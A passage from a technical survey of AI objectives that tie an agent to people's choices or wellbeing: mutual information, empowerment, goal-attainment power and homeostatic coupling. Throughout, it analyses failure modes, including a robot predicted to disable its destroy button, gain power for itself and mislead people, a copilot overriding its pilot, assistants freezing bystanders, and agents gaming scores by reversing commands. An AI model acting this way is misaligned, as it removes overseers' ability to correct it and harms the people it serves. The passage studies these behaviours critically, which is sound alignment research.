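A commenter objected that the score measures how predictable the world is, whether or not the changes in it are good. Any rule that gives each state its own fixed successor achieves the maximum score for a given variety of states, however bad those successors are. An AI system is likely to find living people harder to predict than ordinary physical processes, so their presence lowers the score and killing them would raise it. The objective would reward the agent for taking control of the world rather than limit its power.

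Salami replied that the objective also rewards variety, since

$$I(S_t;S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1})-H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t),$$

and that a world shaped by people's complex aims would do well on the first term. This does rule out a frozen world, which scores zero. But suppose a room has eight possible arrangements, all equally common over time. If a person lives there and each arrangement has two equally likely successors, the score is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A machine that runs through the eight arrangements in a fixed order scores 3 bits. The two rooms are equally varied, and the empty one wins.

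The inequality also fails in the cases that matter. It assumes that the current state affects the next one only through what people want. An agent that acts on the world directly, like the machine in the empty room, breaks that assumption, and a high score then gives no information about anyone's ideal state. The commenter recommended a KL penalty towards a policy known to be safe instead. Salami answered that it is hard to define a safe policy for every possible situation. That is a fair objection to the penalty, but it does not make the inequality hold.

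### Whether information flow amounts to help

Another online debate began with a supporter's loose summary of Reddy and colleagues' objective. In this version, the agent's only reward was the mutual information between the user's command and the agent's action, plus the mutual information between that action and the change in the environment. The supporter argued that such an agent would depend on instructions and would, to a first approximation, stop moving when the user did, and so would have much of what people want from a corrigible system. The supporter also warned that a more capable version might force people to spend time giving it instructions, and that it would have little reason to explain itself under this objective.

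A critic replied that both terms require only that the information in a command pass through the action into the environment, and that neither refers to what the command means. Suppose a screen asks whether the light should be on (1) or off (0). The user types 1, and the agent places a coin heads up. The coin records the user's answer perfectly, so the agent gets the maximum score even though the light stays off.

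The supporter then relayed a correction, which was that the summary had omitted the flow from the state to the command. This flow is supposed to make the interface intuitive, and the critic would be right about an objective without it. But restoring it doesn't answer the objection by itself. Because of the cancellation in the formula, the coin still scores exactly as well as the light as long as the user types both numbers equally often. It scores worse only if the user reacts, for example by giving up or typing the same number every time. Users of the cursor interface did react to awkward rotations, but they could still reach the target, whereas the light's user has no command that works. The objective penalises this only once the user's typing changes.

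A small comparison separates the three objectives in these debates. A person types 1 or 0 at random, equally often, to set the light.

| What the agent does | State with next state | Command with state and next state | Command with action, plus action with next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the light as typed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Sets a coin as typed and ignores the light | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
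| Switches the light on and off by a timer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sets the light as typed, and a dial at random to one of four positions | 0 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |

Salami's objective favours the timer, because the person's choices make the light unpredictable. The supporter's summary favours the agent that also turns the dial, since every distinguishable action it invents adds to the second term. Reddy and colleagues' objective rewards neither the timer nor the dial, because the person's command has to be one of the two variables. It still doesn't distinguish the light from the coin. It also doesn't fully justify the supporter's claim about stopping. When the person types nothing, the score is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to act or to stay still.

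### Relating the human's policy to the agent's

*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) applies the relation to whole policies instead of single commands. It measures the maximum possible mutual information between the human's current policy and the AI's later policy. An AI scores well if the person can install different policies in it. An AI that just jumps left whenever the person does scores zero, because its policy never changes.

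The post illustrates the contrast with plain reward maximisation in a small game about painting a room red or blue. The person can reprogram the AI at a terminal, but the AI can disable the terminal or force a colour. The best policy forces one colour under almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room. This leaves the person with minimal control over the AI's policy, which the proposed measure counts as a loss.

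The measure does not require the AI to follow the person's intentions, though. The post acknowledges that an AI can score just as well by adopting the opposite of every requested policy, or by killing the person immediately before making the change they asked for. The commenter tailcalled adds that an AI maximising the score would prefer harmless concessions, such as letting people change how it behaves in situations that never arise. It could also attach unacceptable conditions to its obedience, because the score depends on what people could do, however unlikely they are to do it. Another commenter imagined $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones. Free choice among the bad policies is worth about 166 bits and free choice among the good ones about 100, so an AI that offers only bad options scores higher than one that offers only good options. The post presents the measure as a way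 to describe one aspect of corrigibility and warns against letting a capable AI optimise it.

### Written principles and language models

Language models offer a version of the command that already has a meaning. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, treat a short list of principles, which they call a constitution, as the command. Their method, SAMI, trains a model to increase

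$$I(y;c\mid x),$$

the information between its response $y$ and the constitution $c$, given the user's query $x$. It needs no human ratings and no examples of good answers.

Another language model writes principles and their opposites, such as being concise and being long-winded. SAMI combines these into contrasting constitutions and has the model being trained answer each query under two of them. It then compares each response's probability under its own constitution with its probability under the other. A response that is equally probable under both adds nothing to the estimate of mutual information, while one that is four times as probable under its own adds $\log_2(4/2.5)$, or 0.68 bits, where 2.5 is the average of 4 and 1. Training raises these contributions, and a matching comparison between the two responses makes the estimate more stable.

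Fränken and colleagues applied this to Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 judged which of two responses followed the principles better. After three rounds, the trained model beat the original on 66% of queries testing helpfulness and 77% of those testing harmlessness. When asked how to pick a lock, the original gave instructions, while the trained model recommended a locksmith. The trained model also beat a version that Mistral's developers had tuned to follow instructions, on 54% of helpfulness queries and 57% of harmlessness queries. Each test had 250 queries, so the 54% is barely distinguishable from an even split.

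The method also worked with principles that the model had not seen in training. Fränken and colleagues trained the larger Llama 3 70B on 15 principles for writing summaries, such as talking like a pirate. Its summaries beat the original model's 60% of the time on those principles and 63% of the time on five new ones. When the model reasoned about the principles before writing, these win rates rose to 68% and 67%. This suggests that it learned something about following principles in general, rather than just a fixed set of styles.

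Like the reversing cart, a model that rambled when told to be concise and was brief when told to ramble would score as well as an obedient one. Training works because the original model already has a slight tendency to follow instructions, and Fränken and colleagues say the method needs at least that.

A response can also reveal its constitution without following it, for instance by including a particular nonsense word. Fränken and colleagues report that too much training produces "gibberish". They keep the model close to its starting point by training Mistral 7B for only 12 steps total, rather than using a KL penalty, which added complexity and did not help in early tests. They also warn that the same method could train a model to follow harmful principles. The objective measures how strongly the response depends on the constitution, so someone still has to choose a good one.

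*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (2026) replaces the constitution with the prompt itself. For each prompt, the method trains a model to prefer its response to that prompt over its response to an unrelated one. On models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this improved personalised answers by 3–16% over prompting alone in most cases, and by 51% for one small model. It also raised results on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by 1–20%. The training signal contains no information about which answers are correct, so these gains must come from abilities the models already had.

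Ordinary preference training is mathematically close to these methods. *InfoPO* (2025) shows that RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, are both special cases of maximising conditional mutual information. But preference data also label the better answer in each pair, so a model that reversed every preference would do badly in training. If a model starts with no useful tendency, these labels teach it which answers to prefer, which maximising mutual information alone can't do.

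## Enlarging what the human can bring about

A mutual-information bonus counts only the influence that people actually use. If someone never takes the fire exit, the bonus gives an assistant no reason to keep it unlocked. Empowerment also counts the influence that people could have but don't use. Klyubin and others (2005) defined it as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action or series of actions the person takes, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The maximum runs over every way the person might choose among their actions. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity.

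Suppose someone has to leave a room by one of four exits, and only the exit they take matters. If they chose all four equally often, their choice and the outcome would share 2 bits of information. No other way of choosing gives more, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant locks two of the exits, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the person always uses the same exit, the realised mutual information is zero whether four exits are open or two, because their choice never varies. Their empowerment is still 2 bits with four exits open and 1 bit with two.

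The cart at the fork shows the same difference. If the person signals right only one time in 20, a cart that follows the signals earns 0.01 less reward per round than one that always goes left. Following carries 0.29 bits of realised mutual information, so a bonus on that quantity needs a weight above 0.035 to make following best. An empowerment bonus counts following as a full bit however rarely the person signals right, so any weight above 0.01 is enough. If the person has not yet signalled right, only the empowerment bonus rewards the cart for being ready to follow that signal.

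Empowerment doesn't solve reversal, though. A cart that does the opposite of every signal also gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, because they could steer it perfectly by pointing the wrong way. Empowerment is harder to estimate than realised mutual information, since it depends on behaviour that the person may never show. Most working methods therefore either approximate it or use realised mutual information instead.

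### Training assistants to empower their users

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate an artificial agent to increase its own influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea of maximising a human's empowerment, rather than the agent's, to Salge and Polani (2017), who made it part of a proposed replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics.

Du and others (2020) added an empowerment term to an assistant's reward. They simulated random actions from the current state and used the spread of the resulting end states as a proxy for empowerment. In the video game Lunar Lander, they trained a copilot on the game's reward plus this term. At suitable weights, the copilot steadied the craft and helped pilots land. When the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground.

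The spread of end states also differs slightly from influence, since a boat that the wind blows about at random would score well even if its rudder did nothing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with learned estimates. Their assistant maximises what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big],$$

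where $a^H_t$ is the human's action and $s^+$ is a state at a random later time, typically about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The formula has no maximum over human behaviour. It is the realised mutual information, so it counts what people do rather than what they could do. An assistant trained on it would give no credit for an exit that nobody uses.

The assistant's reward for a single step is an estimate of

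$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}.$$

This reward is positive when the human's action made the later state more likely than their average behaviour would have. If pressing a key makes someone four times as likely to end up in the room they reach, the step earns 2 bits. Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio by training three neural networks that each output a list of numbers. The first describes the present situation with both players' actions, the second describes it without the human's action, and the third describes a later state. Training makes the descriptions of a situation and a later state match more closely if they come from the same run of the game, and less closely if they come from different runs. Subtracting the second network's match with the later state from the first's approximates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is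 best. The descriptions are successor representations, which summarise the states likely to follow.

The first test was a grid in which a simulated human walks to a goal while the assistant moves blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method and Du and others' method ended with similar scores, although the new one learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, Du and others' method did worse than an assistant acting at random. The second test used the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant saw only images and the simulated human imitated recorded players. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

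| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Spread of end states (Du and others) | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored 21% to 40% above the random assistant. Its lead over reward inference is less impressive than it looks, because reward inference did no better than random in one kitchen and much worse in another. In one episode, the assistant waited until the human put an onion into an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant trained on the number of dishes would probably have filled the other pot first, but this one gained more reward by helping the human's choice of pot have an effect.

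Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. They assume that the human takes better actions more often, that every state is reachable, and that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Under these assumptions, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the human's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of effective empowerment. The result depends heavily on the even spread of goals, which gives as much weight to where a grain of dust lands as to anything a person might want.

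Unlike any of these tests, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* involved real people. Its method, Empower, adjusts a language model using only existing text written by people. It teaches the model to complete the parts that almost anyone would write the same way and to leave the rest to the user. This is probably connected to empowerment because predictable text reflects little of the writer's choice. If the next word is 99% certain, typing it conveys about 0.01 bits, whereas a decision between two equally likely continuations conveys 1 bit. An assistant that types the predictable parts lets the person put their effort into the decisions.

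Eighteen people tried a coding assistant trained in this way against a strong baseline. They preferred it 78% of the time ($p = 0.015$) and accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate. If each person stated one preference, 78% means 14 of the 18, and the $p$-value is one-sided. A two-sided test would give 0.031. The result is encouraging for a method that needs no ratings from users, but the study was small and covered only one kind of work. It also shows that people like an assistant that steps back at the right moment, but not that maximising empowerment is good for them.

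### From attained goals to possible influence

Empowerment has no term for what a person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ask how far it can come apart from the ability to get it. In their model a human holds one of $N$ equally likely goals, which the assistant can't see, and $\xi$ stands for the whole sequence of states that follows. They prove that

$$B \;\leq\; I(G;\xi) \;\leq\; I(A\to\xi) \;\leq\; \mathfrak{E}.$$

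The smallest quantity, $B$, depends on how reliably the human would attain each goal if they pursued it. In the simplest case, they attain every goal with the same probability $c$, no sequence of events satisfies two goals at once, and time is not discounted. If $c$ is above $1/N$,

$$B=\log_2 N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and $B$ is zero otherwise. With four goals and $c=0.9$, $B$ is 1.37 bits.

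The next quantity, $I(G;\xi)$, is goal revelation, or how much an observer could learn about the human's goal from the events. It is at least $B$, because an observer could guess that the human wanted whatever goal they attained, and that guess is usually right if people usually get what they pursue.

The quantity $I(A\to\xi)$ is directed information. At each step it measures how much information the human's actions so far give about the next state, but not how states affect later actions. The goal influences the world only through the human's actions, so the information that events carry about the goal can't exceed this quantity. Empowerment is the maximum of directed information over all possible behaviour, so it is at least as large as the directed information the human's actual behaviour produces.

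If the room with four exits has one goal behind each exit and all the doors work, all four quantities equal 2 bits. However, the inequalities allow a larger quantity to be high when attainment is low, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct two such cases in which attainment is zero.

In the first case, an assistant chooses between two interfaces for a human with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface is a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the human can flip one switch or leave them alone, so there are eight options per step and empowerment is $3\log_2 8$, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the human move directly to one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or stay where they are, so there are 13 possible histories and empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment picks the switchboard,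 even though the human then can't reach any of their goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

The assistant mistakenly values influence over things that are irrelevant to any goal. People usually care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies, and any rich environment has far more of these irrelevant details than goals. Designers could measure empowerment only over states people care about, but they would then have to supply some of the knowledge about goals that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

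The second case concerns goal revelation. Any interface can be rewired so that pursuing one goal produces the events that used to follow from pursuing another. By the relabelling theorem, revelation is unchanged under any such permutation. But if no goal keeps its original outcome and the old interface never delivered a wrong goal, every probability of attainment drops to zero. In the earlier two-goal example, the rewiring lowers $B$ from 0.53 bits to 0.

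So no formula based on revelation, or on any other statistic that relabelling leaves unchanged, can guarantee that people get anything they want. However, the theorem assumes that the human keeps acting as before. People who can see the rewiring may learn to compensate, as the users of the inverted mouse did, and their attainment then recovers. The danger is greatest where people can't tell what the interface has done or can't undo it.

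Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal and none was mislabelled, so neither failure could occur. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor $B$ 0.27. When the situations were compared in groups of 50, empowerment and revelation were highest in the same situation in 58% of groups, and revelation and the floor in 42%. The measures therefore tend to rise together, but even in these favourable conditions, assistants that maximised different measures would often make different choices.

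A related bound could help operators monitor a system in use. It needs only $\bar P$, the share of interactions in which users attain their goal, and $\bar K$, the average number of possible goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not. Revelation is at least the KL divergence between a yes-or-no event with probability $\bar P$ and one with probability $\bar K/N$. The operator also has to check that $\bar P$ is larger than $\bar K/N$, because the bound can be positive even when users never attain their goal. With four possible goals, for example, it is 0.42 bits if each interaction brings about one goal but never the intended one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound as a measurement but warn against training on it, because that would give the system an incentive to distort it.

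### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build the objective from goal attainment. Their robot never tries to learn which goal a person holds. It considers a wide range of goals the person might have and uses a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. For every goal $g$ it computes $C_h(g)$, the probability that person $h$ would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power is

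$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, the same as their empowerment in the room with the exits. The exponent $\zeta$ makes reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. It must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose each of the four doors jams half of the time and the person gets only one try. Their empowerment is then 1 bit, the same as with two doors that always work. With $\zeta=2$ and one goal behind each door, their power is 0 bits with the four unreliable doors and 1 bit with the two reliable ones.

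At the fork, this measure can distinguish the cart that follows from the cart that reverses.

| What the cart does | Designer's reward | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows the signal | 0.9 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reverses the signal | 0.9 | 1 bit | minus infinity |

The last entry assumes that the person points to where they want the parcel. They then attain neither goal, so the entry is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. If power is added to the designer's reward at any weight above 0.1, the cart does best by following the signal rather than reversing it. But if the robot models people as knowing about the reversal and pointing the other way, the reversing cart also gets 1 bit. The measure therefore depends on how accurate this model is. A robot that overestimates how quickly people learn a confusing interface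 will count them as empowered when they aren't.

### Adding up power across people and time

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people in a way that strongly favours those who have least:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The parameter $\xi>0$ sets how averse the robot is to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit of choice each and $\xi$ is 1, so that $P$ is 0. If the robot could raise one person to 10 bits only by reducing the other to none, the total would rise from 2 bits to 10, but $P$ would fall slightly below 0, so the robot would refuse. In general, the robot won't take someone's last bit of choice to benefit $k$ other people with 1 bit each, however much they would gain, as long as $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$. When $\xi$ is 3, this limit is seven people.

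Heitzig and Potham derive most of this form from axioms. One requires that adding an all-powerful person leave $P$ unchanged, for instance, and another that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise it. They acknowledge that some of the axioms are extreme. A further formula combines $P$ over future times and over uncertain outcomes, and penalises unevenness in both:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\geq t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

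Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ set its aversion to power that varies over time and to uncertainty. The robot then favours actions that lead to higher $L$ without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid full maximisation because their formula almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might ruin those aspects.

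They derive several kinds of behaviour from small models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes chooses badly. Suppose the person picks the option they want 90% of the time when there are two. With $\zeta=2$, their power is 0.70 bits with two options, rises to 1.34 bits with eight, and falls back to 0.70 bits with 32, because they then pick the wrong option more than three-quarters of the time. Empowerment rises with every extra option, so an assistant that maximised it would keep adding options.

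In another model, the robot must carry out one of two irreversible orders, and the person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person gets what they want with a discounted probability of 0.89. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly because each question gives the person another chance to make a mistake. The calculation assumes that $\gamma_r$ is zero, so the robot considers only the person's current power.

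| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Derived in a small model |
| Asks for confirmation before irreversible acts | Derived in a small model |
| Commits in advance to how it will react to orders | Derived in a small model |
| Allows people to pause it but not to destroy it | Derived for most settings of a small model |
| Withholds the means of harming others | Informal argument |
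| Follows social norms and shares resources equally | Informal argument |
| Gains more power for itself than it gives to people | Informal argument |
| Misleads people about one another if this helps them coordinate | Informal argument |

Nobody has yet tested any of these predictions in a trained system. Heitzig and Potham leave that to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to break the design.

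Heitzig and Potham's robot disables its destroy button because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects people to press it too often or to lose too much while the robot is paused. Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility among the properties they expect, but Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility rule out this sort of interference with a shutdown button. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would defend itself more strongly, and people would lose the simplest way to correct the mistake.

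### People the assistant doesn't serve

Most work on empowerment considers one human and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) added a bystander who shares the space but whom the assistant has no instructions to help. They measure disempowerment as the bystander's effective empowerment with an assistant that acts at random minus their effective empowerment with the trained assistant, summed over a run. Any positive difference counts as disempowerment.

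The experiments used randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walked to their goals by the shortest path, and boxes could block their way. Each assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues also varied the assistant's abilities and used 100 layouts for each set. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

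| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% covers both objectives and all four sets of abilities. For assistants that maximise empowerment, the range is 27% to 56%. The 96% comes from assistants that infer the user's goal and can freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and freezing removes the interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's influence already assumed a bystander who moved at random. The two objectives differed significantly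 only for assistants that could move any box.

Individual runs show how the losses happened. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box in place because the user had no use for the corner.

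The choice of reference matters in the corner case. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so by comparison an assistant that ignores the bystander counts as disempowering them. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. Freezing someone or standing on their goal is a loss by either standard. The percentages combine these cases and give a tiny loss the same weight as a large one. They show that helping one person often disempowers another to some degree, but they give little indication of how much harm to expect outside a small grid where space is scarce.

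As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. However, the user earned significantly less reward. An equal sum is only one possible compromise. The measure $P$ would give more weight to whoever had less power, which would usually favour a trapped bystander over a user who could already go almost anywhere. To use either objective, the assistant has to know who else is affected and what actions they can take, which is much easier on a grid than in an office.

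### Whether empowerment is almost enough

Some supporters see empowerment as the main goal for very capable AI systems, as well as a useful term in an assistant's objective. In a long online debate about this view, its proponent argued that plans for very different ends have the same early stages. Someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to explore the planets both need to stay alive and benefit from knowledge, money and freedom of movement. The further ahead people look, the more their present needs overlap. The proponent concluded that an AI that increases people's options today serves their long-term values, even if nobody can say what those values are.

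The proponent adds that human values are complex and change over time, so errors in any model of them accumulate. A designer should therefore allow for a wide range of future values, which empowerment roughly serves. The argument is weakest for short-term wishes, and there the proponent would use a learned model of human values. On this view, empowerment is almost sufficient by itself.

Critics reply that people want many things for their own sake. Evolution may have given humans curiosity and a sense of fun because these tended to increase their ancestors' power, but that doesn't mean people want fun in order to gain power. An AI that tried only to increase people's power would therefore have a different goal from theirs. The proponent answers that evolution's approximations of empowerment explain most human motives, and that the main exceptions concern sex. But as a critic points out, even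 a few exceptions could determine what people do once they have almost unlimited power.

The other main objection is that people often choose to reduce their own options. Critics give the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. One critic imagines a person who decides, after 500 good years, that their life should end. The proponent accepts that the AI would oppose that decision but considers this an advantage of the objective, since most people would want help with the cause of such a wish. On ordinary spending, the proponent argues that people usually exchange one sort of power for another, such as money for friendship, but offers an expensive meal eaten alone as a real exception.

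The hovering copilot of Du and others became a test case. The proponent attributes the hovering to a badly chosen weight and a game that ends too soon. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing, landing safely would leave the pilot with more options than hovering until the fuel ran out. The critic replies that the AI's behaviour then depends on how far ahead it looks. If the horizon is too short, the craft hovers, and if it is too long, the AI always favours saving over spending.

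A variant of the room with four exits supports the critic. Three of the doors lead to rooms just like the first, and the fourth leads to a garden with no way back, where the person wants to stay for good. If the assistant leaves every door open, the person has 2 bits of empowerment at the first step, walks into the garden, and has none afterwards. If it locks the garden door, they have 1.58 bits at every step, which gives a higher total at any discount factor above about 0.21. A longer horizon therefore strengthens the assistant's case for locking the door, while the proponent's fuel example suggests the opposite. Both examples are sound, because looking further ahead helps when the person's goal leaves them with options afterwards but hurts when the goal is where they want to stop.

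The convergence argument therefore supports empowerment early in a plan, but it doesn't show when the person has enough options and should use them. Heitzig and Potham's robot avoids this problem in the model of irreversible orders only because it ignores future power there. If it gave future power enough weight, it could have a reason to lock the garden door too.

### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a formal account of a closely related mistake. They study reward functions that people write or that machines learn from people's choices, rather than empowerment. Write $r(s)$ for what a state is worth in itself and $V_*(s)$ for the state's value as a starting point, which is how much more reward than average can follow from it under the best policy. A substitute reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after shifting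 and rescaling,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

with $\beta$ above 0. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can eventually reach an intermediate state worth $-1$, where it can stay indefinitely or move on to a goal worth a large amount $M$. After the goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

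Suppose someone lives through 98 ordinary days, spends one unpleasant day packing, and then has a holiday worth 100. This cycle earns 99 in 100 days, or 0.99 a day, the best possible average. The packing day has a value $V_*$ about 97 above that of an ordinary day because the holiday comes next. A substitute reward with a $\beta$ of only 0.03 therefore gives packing a reward of about +2 instead of −1. An agent that maximises this substitute would get about 1.02 a day from the full cycle and 2 a day from packing forever, so it packs forever. The person's true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible result.

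Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen at any degree of conflation, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait for it is long enough. They identify two features that make an environment dangerous: the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and the agent can remain in unrewarding states that lead to them.

The objections to empowerment describe environments with the same features. A craft can hover until its fuel runs out but lands only once, and a person can save money for decades but spend it only once. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent at every step for being in states that are useful mainly because of what they lead to. The theorem doesn't apply directly, since empowerment is not the same function as $V_*$, and Marklund and colleagues expect few real rewards to fit their exact definition. But their example shows why adding a little empowerment to an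 accurate reward is not automatically safe. The size of the bonus matters less than whether the agent can keep collecting it without reaching the goal.

Learning people's rewards from their choices doesn't avoid the problem either. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream, they may like vegetables or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards they see in two short sequences. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider where each sequence leads, the method can learn the value function instead of the reward. This happens, apart from a constant, given unlimited data when each comparison covers a single step from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever. Longer sequences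 would teach it a mixture of the reward and value functions, and even a small share of the value function can be enough to cause this failure. A designer who gives up on empowerment because it rewards means instead of ends could therefore reintroduce the same error by learning a reward from human choices.

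## Tying the agent's internal state to another's

A coupling term can also depend on another's condition instead of their choices. The idea comes from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a safe range. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has an internal quantity, such as an energy reserve, and a set point at which that quantity should stay. A number called the drive, $D$, rises as the quantity moves away from the set point. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has fallen, times a scale factor $k$:

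$$r_{t+1} = k\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t+1} = k\Big[D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t\Big].$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it maximises its return by keeping the discounted average of its later drives low. Homeostatic coupling adds a share of a partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

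The return then equals the agent's return from its own drive plus $w$ times its return from the partner's drive. This is the coupled objective again, with the agent's own need in $J_0$, the partner's need in $C$ and $w$ as the coupling weight.

### Seeing a need and being affected by it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether such a term leads agents to help. Their simplest game follows experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other, the partner, which cannot act. Each agent has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy lasts until the agent eats. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps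 in a row.

Yoshida and Man trained the possessor with PPO under four conditions, 20 times each. The coupling weight was 0.5 wherever the partner's drive counted.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
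| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the partner is low |

Without coupling, the possessor has no reason to share. Each time it passes food, it has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which eating would have prevented, and seeing the partner's energy doesn't reduce that risk. The early end of the run gives it no reason to share either, because a possessor that always eats stays at its set point and expects no further reward. The failure to help in the cognitive condition therefore follows from the rules of the game. The experiment does show that a standard learning algorithm finds the helping policy once the partner's drive counts, and that the possessor wastes less food if it can also see when help is needed.

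Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two larger worlds. In a row of five positions, food was at one end and the trapped partner at the other, so the possessor had to get the food and carry it to the partner. In an open field, both agents could move, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Agents again learned to help only with coupling.

The result from the field is more informative because an uncoupled agent there could have had a selfish reason to help. A partner that can move might rescue it after its next accident. Even so, the uncoupled agents didn't learn to trade help in this way.

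### Why the choice flips at a threshold

Suppose one item of food would lower the agent's own drive by $b_{\text{own}}$ if it ate and the partner's drive by $b_{\text{partner}}$ if it passed the food on. Eating lowers the coupled drive by $b_{\text{own}}$, and passing lowers it by $w\,b_{\text{partner}}$. Looking one step ahead, the agent should pass the food when

$$w > \frac{b_{\text{own}}}{b_{\text{partner}}}.$$

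If the weight an agent gives its partner's drive is below a threshold, the partner's need doesn't change what the agent does, because the agent can't pass on part of the food. In Yoshida and Man's game, low energy adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. When the agent holding the food has high energy and its partner has low energy, eating prevents a 10% risk of low energy, which is worth 0.294, while passing the food removes the partner's full 2.94. The threshold is therefore 0.294/2.94, or 0.1. When both have low energy, the food is worth the same to each and the threshold is 1, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 should feed itself first.

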